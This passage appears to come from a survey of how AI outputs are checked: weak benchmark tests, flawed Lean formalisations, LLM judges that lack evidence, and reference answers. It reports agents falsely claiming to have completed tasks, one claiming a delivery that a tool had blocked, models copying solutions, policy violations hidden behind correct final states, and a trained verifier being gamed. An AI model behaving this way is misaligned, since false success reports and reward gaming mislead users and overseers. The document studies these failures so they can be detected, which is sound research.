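Auditing tasks that a model often fails is a good way to find false rejections but a poor way to find false acceptances, because models easily pass tasks whose tests are too weak, and those tasks never enter the audit. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate audit that looked for such tasks by having an automated attacker repeatedly revise its attempts to find an incorrect solution that passed. It succeeded on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the sample, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. Because the attacker deliberately looks for holes in the tests, ordinary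 solutions will wrongly pass much less often.

### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that also come from the histories of real projects. It later audited the 731 public tasks in this benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this process identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

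This audit covered both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. It found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading task descriptions, and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

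The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it only counts tasks whose checks reject good work, so the two are fairly consistent.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of the 80 percentage points came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. In others, the model may have guessed a requirement that the description left out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

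Newer benchmarks use tests designed to avoid these problems. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The tests check only the program's behaviour, so the names of internal functions don't matter.

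An AI agent wrote the tests for ProgramBench. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the benchmark's creators kept only tests that passed on the original program and failed on a dummy one. This screening removes tests that reject the original or accept the dummy, but it can't show that the remaining tests would accept every faithful copy or reject a copy with a subtle fault. Vetto released its own set of 50 tasks in the same format and added further controls for fairness and ways of cheating.

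OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after its release. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This seems reasonable, especially since OpenAI found that AI agents can now do much of the auditing.

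### Checks where only a failure is informative

Many checks are useful mainly for finding faults. A sorting function that returns [3, 1, 2] is broken, but one that sorts three example lists correctly may still fail on an empty list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks one-sided, because a failure is strong evidence that the output is wrong, while a pass only means that the check found no fault.

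These measurements used solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The public tests in the table are the example tests that come with a programming problem. The puzzle check confirms that an answer has the right format and uses permitted values, without solving the puzzle.

| Benchmark | Check | Wrong solutions that fail | Passing solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
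| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and value rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |

The tests for CodeContests and TACO catch similar shares of wrong solutions, but a pass on TACO is three times as likely to be wrong. The reason is that the model solves far fewer TACO problems. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and c the share of wrong ones that the tests catch. If every correct solution passes, the share of passes that are wrong is

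(1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The figures in the table imply that about 6% of the TACO solutions were correct, against about 25% for CodeContests. Out of 100 TACO solutions, about 94 are wrong, and around 11 of those pass the tests, alongside the 6 correct ones. The tests alone therefore can't show how trustworthy a pass is. A pass on the same tests is much better evidence that a solution is correct when the model is usually right, as long as its remaining mistakes aren't harder to catch.

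Adding tests catches more wrong solutions, but the new tests can also reject correct ones. Researchers have tried this on HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short Python functions. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's test suite 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, so many solutions that had counted as correct were failing on untested cases. For MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's samples that a longer suite rejected. When researchers inspected these disagreements, they found that only about half of the solutions were wrong and that the longer suite had rejected correct code in the other half.

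Adding tests can make a test suite accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more correct ones, especially when nobody checks the new tests. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, an LLM wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Calling a check one-sided assumes that every correct output passes. That is reasonable for programming contests, where the problem states exactly what the program should print. It doesn't hold for the pylint task, where a failure may only mean that the model chose a different name for a function. It also doesn't always hold for agents that carry out tasks on websites. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that rule-based checks tend to under-report these agents' success, which can happen when an agent does what the user wanted in a way the rule's author hadn't considered.

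### Formal proofs

Proof checkers are the strictest rule-based checks in use. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, theorems and proofs are written as code, and a program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the original English problem.

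A Lean translation of a problem can differ from the original in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets this may write a theorem that is false or much easier than intended. Other mistakes are more ordinary. One translation includes the inequality to be proved but omits the question of when its two sides are equal.

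Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. Most of the warnings point only to possible errors, and many problems appear in several versions, so the count is a poor measure of how common errors are. For 398 of the warnings, the tools proved that something was wrong, such as a theorem having a counterexample. Half of these came from axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model may be able to cite it instead of proving anything.

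The errors can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven flaws and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, some translations were too weak, and scores fell when people repaired them. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't mean the individual problems are sound.

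In a well-known example, an AI system called Aristotle found a valid proof of the formal statement of Problem 124, from a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant to ask, but nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial.

The software around the kernel has also had bugs. Before version 4.20, one Lean command could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter tool for checking submitted proofs.

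Formal proof is still strong evidence. With Lean, a mathematician only has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than an entire argument that may be hundreds of pages long. That check is necessary, though, and it is often skipped in benchmarks with thousands of automatically translated statements.

### Combining rules with models

Despite these errors, rule-based checks have several advantages. They need little computing power. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on five ordinary computing nodes without specialised AI chips. The checks are also repeatable, so two laboratories with the same program and settings should get the same result. People can read the rules, so anyone who opens the pylint test can see the line that imports `get_annotation`. Once someone corrects a rule, the correction applies to every later output.

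Answer matchers also make their mistakes in a convenient pattern. Since they are nearly always right when they accept an answer, an evaluator only needs a second opinion on the answers they reject. A hybrid check does exactly this. The rule goes first, and an LLM looks at an answer only if the rule has turned it down. If the rule has recall R, and the LLM accepts a share m of the correct answers that the rule rejected, the recall of the combination is

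R + (1 − R) × m

On one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the rule had a recall of 0.935, and a small LLM accepted half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected. The formula gives a combined recall of 0.968, which matches the measured figure. Precision fell slightly, from 0.995 to 0.986, because the LLM also accepted some wrong answers. An evaluator who only wants to compare models would probably accept slightly lower precision in exchange for the higher recall.

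Hybrids also help when developers use the check to train a model. Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the rule alone and with a hybrid. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with the rule and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. On science questions, where the rule had missed more than half of the correct answers, a hybrid with a different LLM raised the score from 41.4 to 45.0. However, an LLM that they had trained to recognise correct answers did better in tests beforehand, but the model in training learned to get wrong answers past it.

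Xu, Li and colleagues built a version that needs less computing by training a small LLM, TinyV, to spot correct answers that the rule had rejected. It added only 6% to the computing needed for training. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another. For the first model, almost all of the gain came from a benchmark they had assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers, where its score rose by 10 points. On the other three, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.0. The rule was also known to wrongly reject correct answers to the training questions. A hybrid seems to be worth the extra computing when correct answers can take many forms, and to make little difference when most answers are plain numbers.

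## What an LLM judge cannot tell from the text it is shown

When an LLM decides whether 45° matches a reference answer of π/4, everything it needs is in the prompt. But an LLM judging the airline's agent may see only the conversation, and it would need a database record to confirm that the $686 refund exists.

### A hundred identical messages

Suppose 100 conversations end with the agent writing "We've sent $686 back to your card", and in 20 of them there is no refund. A judge that reads only the closing message gets the same input 100 times, so it can't treat the 20 differently from the 80. If it passes each conversation with probability q, the expected number of errors is

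20q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 60q

This is smallest when q = 1, so the judge passes everything and makes 20 errors. No judge can do better on average, however capable the model is. More generally, if a share p of the outputs with a given text are bad, a judge that sees only that text will be wrong about at least the smaller of p and 1 − p of them.

Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. Let T be whether the refund exists, X the text the judge receives, and V its verdict. If T can affect V only through X, then

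I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A better prompt or longer reasoning can help a judge use the information in the text, but can't add any.

The inequality doesn't imply that judges use all the information in a text, or that the text is uninformative. Real agents don't write identical messages, and the wording may differ slightly when something has gone wrong. A judge can also use what the model learned in training, for example to reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without a reference text. But that knowledge doesn't include whether this airline paid this customer yesterday. Knowing that such agents fail 20% of the time would help the judge choose a single verdict for all 100 conversations, but wouldn't help it identify the 20 in which the agent failed.

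### The same judge with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at a company called Hosho, tested how much it matters whether a judge sees the material that an output was supposed to respect. They ran the same judges on seven public datasets, with and without that material.

In one example, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that they don't give the cost. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Without the passages, the reply looks like a careful refusal to guess. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gives a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

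The clearest measurement uses 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but scored almost the same.

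The document was expected to help, since the question is whether it supports the claim. The more useful result is that using a better judge didn't make up for leaving the document out.

Missing evidence can make a judge too strict as well as too lenient. On a set of news summaries, a judge that wasn't shown the original article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught slightly fewer errors but flagged only 31% of the correct sentences.

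Extra material helps a judge only if it suits the task. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Adding a human-written reference summary to the article reduced the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, probably because the judge objected to true sentences that the reference left out. For questions with a single correct answer, a reference worked better than the source. With long documents, even the right source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

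### Acting on a poorly informed judge

Developers often send a judge's criticisms back to the model so it can revise its answer. Kumar and colleagues tried this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints a program can check, such as the answer's length or format.

| What the model received before revising | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
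| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |

When the model revised its answers using complaints from a judge that saw only the answer, it met 90 constraints it had previously violated and violated 331 it had previously met. This judge didn't know the task, so the comparison is harsher than most real uses. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as happens when a company puts its rules in instructions that the judge never receives. Revising from this judge's complaints still lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8 points, while simply asking the model to revise the same answers raised it by about 6.

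The harm was less clear on a question-answering dataset. Feedback from a judge that wasn't shown the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but a request to revise with no feedback lowered it by 3.0, so most of the loss may come from the revision itself.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Fifty went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the threshold the team had set, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they wrote them. The large measured differences are therefore more trustworthy than the theory behind them.

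### Agents that wrongly report success

The $686 message is an example of false success, where an agent says a task is done but the state of the environment shows that it isn't. Advani measured how often this happens in the 9,876 τ²-bench runs, 1,730 of which failed.

To find the false successes, Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases used to claim completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and phrases used to admit failure or hand over to a person. A run with only the first kind counted as a false success, and a run with only the second as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

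Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed shop runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check and change things, they did so in only 3% of failed runs. If every successful airline run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of the airline agents' claims would be false.

Advani then asked five LLMs to judge about 300 of these runs, using several different prompts. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which together give a suspicion score. Advani measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1. Guessing gets 0.5, and so would any judge reading the 100 identical messages. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's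 last message removed. It got 0.576 with the message included.

Missing information can't fully explain these scores. The judges saw the conversation along with the agent's tool calls and their results, and in the airline and shop tasks the agent changes the database through those calls. Advani also gave three of the judges the task specification, including the list of expected actions. Sonnet's score rose from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama 3.3's stayed the same. With about 100 runs of each kind, changes this small could be due to chance. Much of the evidence was in the prompt, but the judges used it badly, partly because confident language made them more likely to believe the agent had succeeded.

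Very simple classifiers did better. They counted words and word pairs in the text of a run and learned from labelled examples which ones go with false success. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. If an airline's staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge would find 13%, though half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

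The classifiers' success suggests that the text contains more information than the judges extracted from it. But the comparison favours the classifiers, because the labels also depended on wording. A false success had to contain a phrase like "successfully" and a real success did not, so a classifier can do well partly by learning the selection rule. When Advani removed the agents' last messages from the runs, the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924. However, both scores are so far above 0.83 that the same tasks probably appeared in training and testing, which lets a classifier learn which tasks usually fail. When Advani trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, the average AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.70, so an airline would need its own labelled examples.

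Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as those for payments and shopping. The agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on how an agent phrases a message. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent reported a status, 75.8% reported success. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever report failure, and the underlying models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old.

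The best AUROC for a judge on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is little evidence of how well LLMs judge completion. The test compared false successes with honest failures, which are both failed tasks, so a perfect judge would mark them all as incomplete and score about 0.5. The judges also received only a list of the agent's calls, without the results.

All the judges in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and more recent evidence is more encouraging. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents control robots, Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge then looked at the final images, which the agents had already received, and recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. This shows that a judge can catch many false claims of success when it is shown the evidence, though these percentages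 don't measure how often it would doubt a true claim.

LLM judges often see only part of the evidence. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gave judges only the last few steps of a run and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, to match what judges usually receive. One of OpenAI's tools for building agents can shorten older tool results to 500 characters. A judge that appears to have the whole transcript may therefore be missing the line that shows, for example, whether a refund went through.

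### Right results reached the wrong way

Conversely, a test of the final database state cannot detect when an agent breaks the company's rules but still leaves the database exactly as it should be.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among successful runs on the original τ-bench. They used GPT-5 as a judge and gave it the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript. A success counted only if it also passed six further tests:

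- the agent's actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were true
- it had really done what it said it had done
- it reported data accurately
- it respected the customer's wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these tests, depending on the model and domain. Counting those failures lowered GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral scored higher than Kimi when only the database test was used, but lower when the other tests were included.

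Cao and colleagues checked the LLM judge, GPT-5, by reading all 131 successes it flagged for violations in the airline tasks, and confirmed about 94–95% of them. This shows that there were few false alarms, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed. The broad definition of a violation matters more. Leaving a question unanswered disqualifies a run just as breaking the refund policy does, so the 78% figure isn't the share of successes that would have caused serious harm.

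A final-state test also can't detect whether an agent was honest. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at a task about delivering audio clips. In both, the agent tried to deliver the clips without permission and the tool blocked it. One agent apologised, and the other claimed to have delivered them. An automatically written check gave both the full reward because it tested only the final state. Training on that reward would not favour the truthful reply.

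An airline that cares about the policy as well as the refund therefore needs to check the transcript too. A capable LLM judge given the policy seems to be quite good at that.

### Judges that can look things up

The obvious remedy is to let the judge open the database. You et al. use the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for a judge that decides what to check and gathers the evidence itself, for instance by running code or reading files.

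*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 agent runs, which covered web research, files, databases and office software. The measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. When half of the runs are successes, a judge that passes every run has an F1 of 67, so the scores without tools are poor and the scores with them are only fairly good.

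The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for database tasks, at 2 and 6, even though a judge can query a database directly. The record of a database task probably already includes many queries and their results, while a list of mouse clicks shows little of how a slide looks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools, so a stronger model can partly make up for not having them.

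*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that inspects a computer or phone after an agent has finished using it. The judge separates attested evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's message that it saved the file. It can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If it can't find enough evidence, it abstains.

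This table compares it with a judge that sees only recorded observations, such as screenshots, and with a program that an LLM writes to inspect the device. All three used the same model, and abstentions count as rejections.

| Check | Android: bad runs passed | Android: good runs passed | Desktop: bad runs passed | Desktop: good runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with recorded observations | 15.4% | 69.7% | 27.9% | 75.0% |
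| LLM-written program | 16.9% | 84.8% | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 13.9% | 71.3% |

VeriCUA halved the false acceptance rate in both settings. The LLM-written program could also read the state of the device, but it passed about as many bad runs as the judge with recorded observations. Access to the state wasn't enough to lower the rate, so the way VeriCUA searched for and weighed evidence seems to have mattered. Some of VeriCUA's advantage on the desktop comes from abstaining, which also made it reject more good runs. The benchmarks' own programs, which mostly check the final state, labelled the runs as good or bad, so the comparison may favour checks that also read the state.

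Ordinary programs that read an application's state can check tasks very well once someone has debugged them. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs, written for 33 desktop applications, with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The programs agreed with people on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge that chose which screenshots to look at agreed on 95. Many of the mistakes in the work being checked were tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell when they belonged in neighbouring cells.

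The first versions of these programs agreed with people only about 85% of the time, not far above the LLM judge's 79%. Wei and colleagues improved them by examining cases where a program and an LLM disagreed, and fixing the program when it was wrong. They also left out 17 tasks that no program could check reliably, including some that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right boxes. So an LLM judge can be useful for finding errors in a state check, and for judging tasks that a state check can't.

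Tools give a judge access to evidence, but the judge can still ignore it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four LLM judges the full record of an agent's work and tools for inspecting the result. After each judge gave a verdict, they had it judge the work again with a false note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. In one case the agent had copied 200 rows into a new database. The judge counted all 200, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly found something missing.

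Across five datasets, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one correct verdict in ten.

Some deference is reasonable, because an expert's opinion is normally evidence and the judges had no reason to suspect a lie. Deference is much harder to defend once the judge has counted the rows. Notes like this are common, since a cheaper check or a human reviewer often looks at the work first. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some in which the note would have corrected a mistake. An airline could instead ask the judge for its verdict before showing it anyone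 else's, and send disagreements to a person.

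## When the judge cannot solve the problem, and when judges err together

A judge with access to the airline's database can confirm that the $686 refund exists. Deciding whether $686 was the right amount may be harder, for example if the customer had already used part of the ticket and the fare rules are complicated. A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still get the answer wrong.

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to check an answer to it, because checking is sometimes easier than solving. It takes a while to find the factors of 8,051 by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. The factors act as a certificate, a short piece of information that makes an answer easy to check. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions another kind of certificate, from optimisation. Suppose an airline wants the cheapest way to buy fuel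 from several suppliers. A certificate can prove that no plan costs less than $2 million, so a plan that costs exactly $2 million must be the cheapest, and nobody has to search through the alternatives.

A reference answer or an automated test also makes checking easier, because the judge doesn't need to solve the problem.

An LLM judge often has to find mistakes on its own, which can take the same knowledge as answering correctly. If the judge shares the misconception that produced an answer, the mistake will look right to it. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false rejection rate in that study was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest.

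### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges could tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. GPT-4o answered questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its choice changed with the order.

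GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues describe scores like GPT-4o's as only slightly better than random guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would choose the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge with consistent preferences unrelated to correctness would score about 50%.

The models scored about as well at judging as at solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Similar scores are limited evidence of similar ability, because choosing between two answers is a different task from producing one, and guessing earns a different score on each. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%), possibly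 because the judges had to read the code without running it.

Judges have improved a lot since then. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5%, Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9%, Gemma-4-31B 88.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4%. The scoring may not match the original exactly, but the improvement over GPT-4o is too large for that to matter much.

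However, these newer judges were grading answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, so their scores don't show how well they can find mistakes in current models' answers. An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that finding those would be harder. When they rebuilt the benchmark from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's fell slightly too.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

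*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined, question by question, the link between a model's ability to solve a question and its ability to judge answers to it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, taking about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and people marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference answer, with their own, or with one written by a person.

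The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with people when grading one response at a time. The measure is Cohen's κ,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the judge and the people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
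|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The judges were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves when they had no human reference answer. When given one, they did reasonably well on the same questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, did better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones could answer more of the questions. But someone who needs an automated judge for difficult work will probably still have some questions the judge can't answer.

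The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average κ was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. References that GPT-4o had written and people had checked gave 0.61, so an evaluator can save time by having experts check a model's answers instead of writing their own. Skipping that check is risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong final answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench.

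Small judges can be useful when good references exist. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave reference answers to 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters and asked them to grade answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. This score overstates its skill because many of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, the two models that wrote the answers were right about 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 89% there.

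### Making the judge answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge solves the task before it sees the output, and accepts the output only if it matches the judge's answer. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an experiment in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the answer in front of it. When the judge committed to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Gozel also examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation tools and found that none of the 24 settings where commit-first judging would make sense used it.

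Gozel then tried the method on four small programming tasks. One model wrote Python functions in batches of eight, and an automatic search kept the two with the best scores as starting points for the next batch. Half of the score came from unit tests and half from an LLM judge. Hidden tests, which the search never used, checked whether the functions were correct.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). Many of the functions also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which have a gap between them. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the line that caused this bug, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. In two runs of 96 functions each, 90 and 93 functions received high scores but failed the hidden tests. When the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, only 4 of 96 functions received high scores but failed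 the tests.

Gozel asked both judges to solve the task themselves. Opus succeeded once in three attempts, and its solutions contained versions of the same mistake. Haiku succeeded all three times.

Commit-first judging removed the problem on this task because Opus happened to commit to a correct solution. None of the 96 functions in either run both received a high score and failed the hidden tests. On another task, reading durations written as text, neither judge found a correct solution in three attempts. Commit-first judging then increased the number of faulty functions with high scores from 37 and 41 in the two original runs to 50 and 75.

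This very small study used one family of judges, and on two of the four tasks the model wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing for the judge to get wrong. Three attempts per judge are also weak evidence of which judge is better at the interval task. Even if both had the same chance of solving it, Haiku would outperform the other judge by this much about one time in five. The study shows that an expensive judge can make a mistake that a cheaper one avoids, but not that this is common.

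Krumdick and colleagues' larger study supports the more general point that a judge's own answer is useful only if it is correct. Giving GPT-4o its own answers as references slightly raised its agreement with people on questions it could answer and didn't help on the others. A sensible precaution is to have the judge solve a sample of the tasks before relying on its grades. This cost Gozel about 15 pence for Opus, but it requires a separate way to tell whether the solutions are right.

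### Better models make mistakes that are harder to find

A judge that works well on one model's answers can do badly on a stronger model's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer questions and then check one another's answers without reference answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop probably isn't only because the stronger model failed on harder problems.

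Whether a judge catches a mistake seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues checked this with another LLM, which found fewer surface-level errors in the stronger models' solutions.

As with unit tests, a pass can still be more trustworthy when the model is usually right. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. Using the two rejection rates above, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

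weak model: (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.32) ≈ 66%

strong model: (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.83) ≈ 82%

The judge improves the weak model's accuracy by 26 percentage points but the strong model's by only 2. With the strong model, bad answers are therefore less of a danger than mistaking the judge's approval for independent confirmation when the judge adds almost nothing to accuracy.

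Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in practice. On fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 when they discarded the answers that GPT-4o rejected. This helped much less for the strongest models. These models are old now, and a current judge would catch many of the mistakes they missed. But the models people most want to check are also current, so better judges don't automatically solve the problem.

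### Why a panel of judges can repeat one mistake

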